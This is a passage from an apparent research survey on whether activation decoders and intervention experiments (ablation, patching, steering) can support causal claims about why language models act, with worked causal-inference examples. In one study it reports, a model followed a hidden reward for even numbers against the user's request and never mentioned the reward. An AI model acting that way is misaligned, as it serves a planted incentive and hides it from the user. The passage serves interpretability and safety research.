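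The autoencoder's own description scored better than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than copies of itself with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, 47 to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. A true description in new words could therefore score worse than a false one in the original words.

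These figures come from one autoencoder, and Denamganaï offers the general explanation as a conjecture. The experiment also assumes that the original description is true. This is a serious weakness, since Lek and colleagues judged 92.6% of claims from Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, the experiment compared two false claims, and a result near 50% would be unsurprising.

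Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoids that assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim. The test replaces one claim with a false alternative and counts the original as *grounded* if the reconstruction score drops by more than a set amount. Of 1,517 claims from a released Qwen autoencoder, about 2% passed. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so the true share of grounded claims is probably higher. Still, the score held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

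A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*, in which false wording carried information that only that pair could use. When a separately trained reconstructor replaced the original, the codes largely stopped working, while true claims remained useful. Larger autoencoders may not have this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French with little loss, and Denamganaï found that another model's rewording usually caused little loss.

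### Training for claims that someone can check

Dingeto's remedy is *decodability supervision*, which changes the subject model instead of the decoder. During training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from the model's activations, and their errors count against the model:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep those facts readable. Afterwards, a newly trained probe tests whether they are readable.

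In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the chosen facts were which words had appeared in the recent text. The probe could then rank an autoencoder's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without this training. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones, choosing the swaps that best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe still reached 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance. The verbalizer improved much less. The words it stated were correct 44 to 46% of the time, up from almost never, so its descriptions conveyed only part of the information in the activation.

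This training gives a safety team an independent check on some claims and only slightly reduces the language model's performance. It doesn't help with facts that nobody chose in advance, and developers can apply it to a finished model only by training that model further. The check also covers only what an activation stores. Replacing the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed Pythia's behaviour, so the model may have made little use of them.

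Another approach is to reward accurate descriptions directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge for the last fifty steps of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which made them less likely to be wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, instead train a model to rebuild the source text from an activation, with rewards for recovering its gist, details, names and numbers. A separate model then answers questions from the rebuilt text. On clinical summaries, this method invented patient names far less often than decoders trained to answer questions directly. Both methods judge accuracy against the source text,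 so neither rewards true claims about the model's processing.

Bazzani and Mossing's tests also give a good reason not to dismiss these descriptions. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. Under almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The descriptions had brought out information that the model encoded but could not readily output. With longer training, however, scores for a book's period peaked early and then fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

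Bazzani and Mossing's test of misleading hints comes closest to testing explanations of why a model behaved as it did. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. Bazzani and Mossing looked at cases where Qwen got the last question wrong and asked whether the square was responsible. They knew the answer because they had rerun the question without the square. Anthropic had used a similar set-up to ask whether the square marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text.

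A judge reading the autoencoder's descriptions got better at this during the first 100 training steps, but the remaining 400 steps and the improvements to the method didn't help further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a completely accurate description of an activation might not show whether the hint caused the answer.

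## Whether accurate prediction can settle what causes a behaviour

Bazzani and Mossing knew whether the black square had caused a wrong answer because they reran the question without it. Researchers measure a decoder's accuracy by comparing its answers with what the model did, without rerunning the model under changed conditions. Causal inference, the study of how evidence can support claims about causes, has exact results on what this kind of evidence can establish.

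### Three levels of causal question

Pearl's ladder has three levels. Suppose C is 1 when a concept is active in a model and 0 when it is inactive, and Y is 1 when the model refuses a request and 0 when it complies.

At the level of *association*, P(Y = 1 | C = 1) is the share of refusals among the cases in which C happened to be active. At the level of *intervention*, P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) is the share of refusals there would be if a researcher switched C on in every case. The word "do" marks a value that somebody set. A *counterfactual* question looks back at a case that has already occurred. If the model refused with C active, would it have complied with C inactive? The estimate takes the form

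P(Y would have been 0 with C = 0 | C = 1, Y = 1)

and statisticians call it the probability of necessity.

The levels can give very different pictures of the same facts. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, nobody else does, and doctors usually prescribe a drug to patients with high blood pressure. Resistant patients who take the drug always survive, and other patients who take it always die. Among patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The drug predicts survival because doctors mostly give it to people who were likely to survive anyway. Withholding the drug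 also saved lives, since about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died if they had taken it.

Joshi and colleagues describe what the evidence at each level leaves open in the case of refusal. A probe that predicts refusals from one layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations makes the model refuse more often, other mechanisms may still contribute, and the effect may not extend to new jailbreaks. At the counterfactual level, the question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

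An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study would need to know to answer its question. For the question of whether C drives refusals, it could be

P(Y = 1 | do(C = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(C = 0))

Evidence *identifies* an estimand if, together with stated assumptions, it leaves only one possible value. A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot identify the estimand if several values would fit even an infinite amount of data of the same kind.

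### Two models with the same predictive score

Imagine two models, A and B. In model A, a hidden factor S, such as whether the request is harmful, is 1 in half of cases. The model refuses exactly when S is 1. The concept C copies S 95% of the time, but nothing later in the computation depends on C. S is a *confounder*, a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlated.

Model B has no hidden factor of this kind. C is 1 with probability 0.5, and Y copies C 95% of the time.

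| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| C active, model refuses | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| C active, model complies | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C inactive, model refuses | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C inactive, model complies | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy of a decoder that reads C | 95% | 95% |
| Refusals after a researcher sets C to 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Refusals after a researcher sets C to 0 | 50% | 5% |

A decoder that predicts refusal from C is right 95% of the time in both models. Its AUC and any other score computed from C and Y are also the same, because each of the four combinations of C and Y occurs equally often in both models. Testing more prompts of the same sort or using a better decoder would not tell the models apart. They would still be indistinguishable if C copied S 99.9% of the time in model A and Y copied C 99.9% of the time in model B.

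C gives equally good warning in both models, so the difference doesn't matter to a team that wants an alarm. But it matters a great deal to a team that hopes to control refusals through C, because setting C to 0 nearly eliminates refusals in model B and has no effect in model A.

An analyst who also recorded S would see that model A refuses every time S is 1, even in the 5% of those cases where C is inactive. The analyst could then conclude that C has no effect, provided that no other hidden factor influences both C and Y. That condition is a causal assumption that has to come from outside the data. The method also needs some cases in which C and S differ, because recording S would add no information if C always copied it.

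### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the problem with models A and B is general. Their theorem concerns *structural causal models*, which contain variables that researchers record and background variables that they do not. Each recorded variable has its own function, which computes it from the background variables and, where relevant, other recorded variables. The model also gives the probability of each combination of background values. Researchers represent an intervention on C by replacing its function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged. Someone who has the whole model can therefore calculate every quantity at all three levels.

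The causal hierarchy theorem concerns what someone can infer from data alone. For a given model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every other model that matches the given model on all the facts at the lower level also matches it on all the facts at the higher level. Evidence from the lower level is then enough to answer every question at the higher one. By the theorem, almost no structural causal model has any such collapse. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possibilities has zero probability of being one of them. The proof covers models with finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

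The word "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that intervention never collapses to association, meaning that for any model there is another with the same pattern of associations but different causal effects. If the recorded variables depend on each other, a single hidden cause behind all of them can reproduce the pattern, much as S does in model A. If none of the variables depend on each other, one can add a dependence that does not show up in the observations.

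Interventions can sometimes answer counterfactual questions. Suppose C is a fair coin flip and Y always equals C. Setting C then determines Y, so an experiment that sets C also answers every question about what would have happened in a single case. If Y equalled C only 95% of the time, the experiment would no longer answer all of these questions.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, proved a companion result using a topological meaning of "almost". They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a *meager* set of models. Being meager is a different kind of smallness from having measure zero, so the exceptions are rare by either measure of size.

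The theorem guarantees only that at least one causal question remains open, and it applies only when researchers add no assumptions to their data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference involves finding modest assumptions that make an effect identifiable. For example, if researchers have recorded all the direct causes of a variable, and the hidden influences on different variables are independent, observing those causes at certain values gives the same prediction for the variable as setting them to those values.

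People who study neural networks start with some causal knowledge of this kind. They know the order of computation, so they can rule out that the model's reply caused an earlier activation. They cannot rule out model A this way, because S could come before both C and the reply.

A trained network is not a random draw, so a result that holds "almost always" may not hold for a particular network. This does not affect claims based on predictive accuracy, because a predictive score is evidence about association, and association alone never determines the effects of interventions.

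### A known average effect can leave a single case open

Suppose a team runs the experiment. A model refuses 70% of the prompts in a test set with C set to 1 and 30% with C set to 0, so C clearly affects refusals. The team then picks one prompt that the model refused with C set to 1 and asks whether the model would have complied if C had been 0.

The answer depends on how the model's reply to each prompt changes with C, and very different sets of prompts could produce the same two rates. In a "reversing" set, the reply follows C on 70% of prompts and does the opposite on the other 30%. In an "unresponsive" set, the reply follows C on only 40% of prompts, and C makes no difference to the reply on the rest.

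| | Reversing set | Unresponsive set |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses only with C at 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Model refuses only with C at 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Model always refuses | 0% | 30% |
| Model never refuses | 0% | 30% |
| Refusals with C set to 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Refusals with C set to 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that C was needed, given a refusal with C at 1 | 100% | 57% |

In the reversing set, every refusal with C at 1 comes from a prompt that follows C, so C was needed every time. In the unresponsive set, 70 of every 100 prompts produce a refusal with C at 1. With C at 0, 40 of those 70 would have produced compliance and 30 would still have produced a refusal. The chance that C was needed for a given refusal in this set is therefore 40/70, or 57%.

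These sets are the two extremes. If r₁ is the refusal rate with C set to 1 and r₀ the rate with C set to 0, at most r₀ of the prompts can produce a refusal in both conditions. The chance that C was needed is therefore at least

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

which is 57% here. An average effect thus gives real information about single cases, and a large one gives a lot. In model B, where the rates are 95% and 5%, C was needed for at least 94.7% of the refusals that occurred with C at 1. Weak effects leave nearly everything open. With rates of 55% and 45%, the chance could be anywhere from 18% to 100%.

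An experiment can find no average effect even when a treatment affects every patient. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a treatment with a survival rate of 50% both among patients who take it and among those who do not. One patient takes it and dies. The treatment may do nothing, in which case the patient would have died anyway. Or it may save half of all patients and kill the other half, in which case this patient would have lived without it. A perfect clinical trial would produce the same results in both situations.

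An investigation of a single incident therefore needs more than an average effect, unless the effect is close to all-or-nothing.

### Legal liability and dates

Huang and colleagues' paper on the Predictive Concept Decoder contains two explanations with very similar support from the decoder, but only one is also backed by experiments.

The decoder claimed about half the time that the model refuses harmful requests because of legal liability, and an entry whose label was partly about law was nearly always among the most active. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to design an experiment that directly tests why the model refused. They treat the active entry as independent corroboration because a separate procedure wrote its label. They reasonably conclude from this that legal concerns are present in the model's representations. In their introduction they go further and suggest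 that liability is "a latent factor that influences model behavior".

That stronger claim is about the effect of an intervention, and the evidence does not establish what that intervention would do. The refusals could easily have come from something like model A. Most requests for help with bombs or robberies concern crimes, so a harmful request could activate legal concepts and separately trigger a refusal. The decoder's mention of liability and the activity of the legal entry are also less independent than they seem, because the decoder answers from the list of active entries, so both come from the same activations. And because the model refused all 50 requests, the test did not compare the entry's activity in refusals with its activity in compliant replies, so it did not show even a correlation between the entry and refusal.

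The other explanation concerns why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often compares decimals incorrectly, answering, for example, that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Huang and colleagues asked their decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering. Around 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates, and entries related to dates were among the most active in more than 90% of cases. This makes intuitive sense, since 9/11 comes after 9/9 in the calendar.

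The reason to believe it, however, is an earlier experiment by Meng and colleagues (2024). They found that neurons related to dates contributed to these errors, and that suppressing those neurons corrected them. A neuron is a single unit of the network, so they intervened on the model itself.

On the decoder's evidence alone, the liability explanation looks slightly stronger. The decoder mentioned liability more often than dates, and the entries relevant to each were active about equally often. Someone who knew only these figures might well trust the wrong explanation. The suppression experiment distinguishes the two.

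Even the date explanation has limits. Meng and colleagues suppressed neurons, while the decoder used directions in its own dictionary, so their experiment did not test whether the entries about dates affect the errors. Huang and colleagues also took the comparison questions from the earlier study and already had its result for comparison. The case shows that the decoder can recover a known cause, but not how often its other explanations would pass the same test.

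### Information that a model holds but does not use

Research on probes had already found a gap between reading a concept from a model's activations and finding what the concept does. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in BERT by removing properties from its activations one at a time. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT's final step predict words from the edited activations. If that step depended on the property, its predictions should get worse.

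Deleting anything from an activation may do some damage, so the researchers also deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. Before any deletion, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
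| Part of speech, basic | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe of BERT could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Probes detected grammatical relations less accurately than phrase boundaries, yet deleting information about those relations from BERT made its predictions much worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property harmed BERT's predictions.

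Six properties are too few to establish much about a correlation, and the result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The researchers had to delete 738 of the 768 directions in each activation to remove these relations, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. The result for phrase boundaries is the convincing one, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information at an earlier layer, so the finding applies only to the last step of the computation. When they repeated the test with the target words hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries did slightly reduce accuracy.

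The figures in this study show that BERT relied heavily on information about parts of speech, though it could do without phrase boundaries. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that BERT hardly needs information about parts of speech.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Every sentence in the training data had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks answer. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in these networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was about as high for networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

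Much of the information about tense came from the initial word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented each word, which were learned earlier from other text. In a similar comparison on the full dataset, starting from random embeddings reduced the accuracy for tense to between 60 and 63%, which is still above chance. In further experiments with artificial tasks, Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded properties that varied randomly with respect to the task.

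These networks were small by current standards, but the lesson probably applies more strongly to large language models. Their training covers so many subjects that their activations must contain much information that is irrelevant to any given reply. A decoder that reports whatever it can read will report some of that information. Training the decoder to predict behaviour limits its reports to information that correlates with the behaviour, but in model A that would still include C.

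### Rerunning the network

A powerful objection to applying any of this to language models is that anyone who has a model's weights can give it the same prompt again, change one activation, and see what it does. By contrast, Bareinboim and colleagues remark that no conceivable experiment could show what a drug would have done for a patient who died untreated, because nobody can revive the patient and try it.

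The theory supports the objection. The hierarchy theorem limits people who do not know the mechanisms behind their data. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that scientists who do know the mechanisms, as in parts of physics and molecular biology, can compute or simulate any causal quantity. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's ladder, lists structural equation models among the things that make counterfactuals computable. A network's weights amount to a structural equation model, because they define each activation as a function of earlier ones and the prompt supplies the background conditions.

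Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. In their example, a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have written if the activations at layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions of the actual case.
2. Set the variable to its new value.
3. Recompute the outcome with the background conditions unchanged.

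In their view, swapping activations between prompts carries out the middle step but lacks the structural model that the other two require.

For raw activations, this seems too strict. The background conditions are the prompt and any random numbers the software used to pick each word. Researchers can save both and rerun the model with the activations swapped. If the model then writes "Rome", it would have written "Rome" in the original run had its activations been swapped there. No further theory is needed. The activations at every position of one layer resemble the exceptional case in which Y always equals C. Together they determine the probabilities for the next word, so a counterfactual has no hidden variation to depend on. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when swapping activations amounts to a true counterfactual as a topic for research.

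If nobody saved the random numbers used to sample the reply, a rerun draws new ones, so researchers can learn only how likely each reply would have been. A rerun also covers only what happens inside the network. Suppose a model working as an agent sent an email that led a colleague to approve a payment. Researchers can find out whether changing an activation would have changed the email, but they cannot compute how the colleague would have responded to a different email.

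The objection shows that counterfactual claims about a network's numbers are testable, which makes neural networks far easier to study than patients or economies. But we test these claims by changing the network and running it again. An outside auditor who has only a decoder's predictions and a record of the model's behaviour cannot do this, and is in no better position than an analyst trying to tell model A from model B.

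### From activations to concepts

Safety claims are usually about concepts rather than raw numbers, as in "The model refused because of legal liability." To test this claim by rerunning the model, researchers must first decide which change to the activations counts as removing the concept. They could set the activation along the relevant direction to zero, set it to its average value, or copy its value from a harmless request. Each choice gives an exact answer about the network, but the answers may differ, and the network's behaviour alone does not determine which answer is about legal liability.

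Concepts that overlap make this worse. Suppose a model's refusals depend only on a direction for harm, and the direction that researchers have labelled "legal liability" points partly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means the two are at right angles.) If an activation contains one unit of harm, deleting the liability direction leaves

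1 − 0.6² = 0.64

units of it. The model may now comply because the edit removed more than a third of the harm signal, although liability had no part in its decision. The rerun would be perfectly accurate, and the conclusion about liability would be wrong.

The label may also be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues point out that it depends on the examples researchers used to find the direction. If the honest texts in a collection are also the formal ones, a direction that separates them from the rest could stand for either honesty or formality. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Researchers can likewise distinguish honesty from formality by using examples in which one varies without the other.

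Such examples can be hard to construct even when researchers have full control of the model. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes experiments on models' explanations of their own answers. The prompt included an expert's opinion in favour of one option as a cue. The researchers gave the model that option as the answer to explain, then switched the cue to a different option while keeping the answer fixed. This changed both which option the expert favoured and whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the paper acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two effects. Some of the explanations were also for answers the model had not chosen, because it had not followed the cue, so they could not be reports of how it had decided.

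A claim about a concept also has to specify what else stays the same. "If the model had not represented legal liability" could mean the same request to build a bomb, with one direction deleted from the model's representations and everything else intact. It could also mean a different request that raises no legal issue, which would also change how the model represents crime, danger and much else. Both counterfactuals are sensible, but the model might refuse in one and comply in the other.

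A researcher can check with a single rerun whether setting a direction to zero would have turned a particular refusal into compliance. To claim that removing the concept of legal liability would have had that effect, the researcher also needs evidence that the direction represents that concept and that the edit did not change anything else that affects refusals.

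## What intervention experiments add and what they leave undecided

Researchers usually change a running model's internal states by ablation, activation patching or steering. In *ablation* they remove part of the internal state, for example by setting a neuron or a direction to zero, and check what the model stops doing. In *activation patching* they copy some activations from a run on one input into a run on another, for example between the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. In *steering* they add a chosen amount of a direction to the activations and see how the output changes.

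Intervention experiments can show what happens to a model's output when researchers change its internal state. This is a question on the middle level of Pearl's ladder of causation, and a score for predicting the model's replies cannot answer it. A successful experiment shows that changing a particular state changes the output under the tested conditions.

### Being enough and being needed

A state is *sufficient* for a behaviour if putting it in place produces the behaviour, and *necessary* if the behaviour stops without it. Pressing a smoke alarm's test button is sufficient to make it sound but not necessary, because smoke sets it off without the button. Similarly, Son and colleagues made models refuse ordinary requests by adding a direction to their activations, but that alone does not show that the models' usual refusals need the direction.

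Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, but a result of "no change" is hard to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier evidence that language models contain backup components, which normally contribute little but take over when researchers disable another component. A component can therefore be fully responsible for a behaviour in an ordinary run and still seem dispensable when ablated. Several components can also contribute to the same behaviour, so that removing any one of them weakens it without stopping it.

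A safety team that wants to prevent a behaviour has to find every mechanism that is sufficient to produce it, including backups. To explain one past reply, a team has to know which of these mechanisms the model used that time.

### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test their autoencoder's descriptions of activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

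To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor R turned both versions back into activations, and the difference between them gave a direction:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this direction to the real activation h, at the line break only:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

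The number α sets the steering strength. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some successes were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in reconstruction.

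Steering with a direction made from the word "mouse" may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a system message contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered at a single token in the system message. Odd answers were more common than when they steered with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

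Both versions of the description mentioned even numbers, and neither included an instruction to write an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that the description captured the model's underlying belief about its situation, which came before its choice of number.

Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. Because the direction was made from the edit, adding it may have the same effect as writing in the prompt that even numbers lose points. On this view, the experiment shows that the state is causally connected to the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. Each would respond to the steering in the same way.

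The weaker reading is safer, partly because the random-direction control rules out only the possibility that any disturbance would make Opus give odd numbers. The original description could still be false, since a direction about penalties might work even if it came from editing a false description or a description of an unrelated activation. Comparing the real edit with edits like these would test the description itself.

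### A patch that works through an unused route

Patching can also succeed by making a network do something it normally does not do. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network small enough to follow by hand. It receives a number x, computes three hidden numbers, and combines them into an output:

hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third hidden number carries the signal from x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

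Patching along a direction v of length one replaces only the amount of v in the activation. If p is the amount in the current run and p′ the amount in the other run, then

h′ = h + (p′ − p)v

Suppose x = 1 in the current run, giving hidden numbers (1, 0, 1), and x = 5 in the other run. We patch along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which weights the first two hidden numbers equally. The patched numbers are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch therefore appears to succeed completely, but it left the third number, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. It used the variation in the first number to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

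The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. The model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model assign the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

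They searched an MLP (a block inside a layer) that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream (the running total to which every block adds its result). In both places they used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. In the table, a shift of 100% means that the average preference for the right name has disappeared.

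| What the researchers patched | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later components barely read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

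Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but copying one direction within it reduced that preference by nearly half. Most of this reduction disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network cannot read. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so the method can find a state that the model uses.

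Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which members of their group developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider the search to have found nothing if the direction it returns flips at most 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters, because several components usually share a signal and three with this much influence would together change the answer.

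Wu and colleagues also show that the three-number network's own signal, the third hidden number, fails the check for illusions. When they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, patching from x = 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The suspect direction, treated the same way, gives 2.6, slightly better than the faithful one. Removing that part shortens both directions, and these figures depend on leaving them that way. Rescaling them to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 for both, and the check cannot pick out the faithful direction in this network with or without rescaling.

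Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because describing the hidden numbers in rotated coordinates makes the two directions swap roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components, so the model's architecture gives some reason to prefer one description. This argument seems right, and the whole-MLP result supports it. Someone who only wants to control the output can still use the suspect direction, but it is a poor guide to how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

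The comparison with the whole state turns out to be useful well beyond this case. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that when researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up:

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. If the rule held exactly for the MLP in GPT-2, the rest of the MLP's state would have an effect of about −55%.

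Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a larger effect can come from how a direction was trained, though published studies often treat it as a sign that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly. In one small Qwen model, a direction trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of replacing the input. By this standard, even the good direction in GPT-2 has a slightly inflated effect, since it shifted the answer by 140.7%, while replacing the whole residual stream shifted it by only 123.6%.

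### Thousands of explanations that pass the same test

Even when an intervention works through the network's usual computation, other explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

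The researchers first ran every possible sub-network with everything else removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in ways consistent with the network's computation. They found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per sub-network.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. XOR can be computed by several algorithms, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tested two algorithms and counted a match as perfect if patching the neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches that could not be simplified further, including some for each algorithm. Together the two searches produced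 45,702 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other.

As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. No network had just one valid interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match.

These are toy networks, and the numbers may not carry over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which could leave fewer explanations for each behaviour. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that worked.

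Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. It doesn't for some purposes, such as switching off a behaviour, where any explanation that identifies a way to do so is enough. But if a team wants to tell a regulator how the model reached its decision, passing a test is weak support for one explanation when thousands of others would also have passed.

### Which concepts belong to the model

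The concepts used in an explanation can be as hard to pin down as the mechanism. Suppose an activation h contains two concepts, honesty and formality, in amounts z₁ and z₂. Their directions d₁ and d₂ are perpendicular and have length one:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂

Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees and adjust the amounts to match:

e₁ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and e₂ = (d₁ − d₂)/√2

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

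Multiplying out gives u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = h. The new directions reconstruct every activation exactly as well as the old ones, but one now represents a blend of honesty and formality, and the other represents the contrast between them. Rotating the directions by any other angle would work too, so a loss that measures only reconstruction cannot determine which set of concepts the model uses.

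More data may not show which account is correct. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve, the same is true of u₁ and u₂, so the two accounts fit any amount of data equally well. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues that no method can recover underlying factors from unlabelled data without additional structure.

Sparsity is one such structure. If a passage contains only honesty, the original amounts are (1, 0) and the rotated ones are about (0.71, 0.71). Training a sparse autoencoder favours the first version because it has fewer active entries. This helps if the model's own concepts are rarely active together, but nobody can confirm whether they are from the reconstruction loss. In practice, two training runs can still produce different dictionaries.

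Pairs of related texts provide a firmer basis for identifying concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from the differences between the two texts' activations. If some pairs differ only in honesty and others only in formality, each difference points along one concept, and a rotated dictionary would need two entries to describe it. Under the method's assumptions, researchers can then recover the concepts that varied, except for their order and scale, without labelling which ones changed in each pair.

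The guarantee depends on what the pairs contain. If sentiment and topic always change together across the pairs, the method cannot separate them. The guarantee also covers only which concepts vary in the activations, so researchers still have to intervene to find out whether the model uses them.

### Training decoders on the results of interventions

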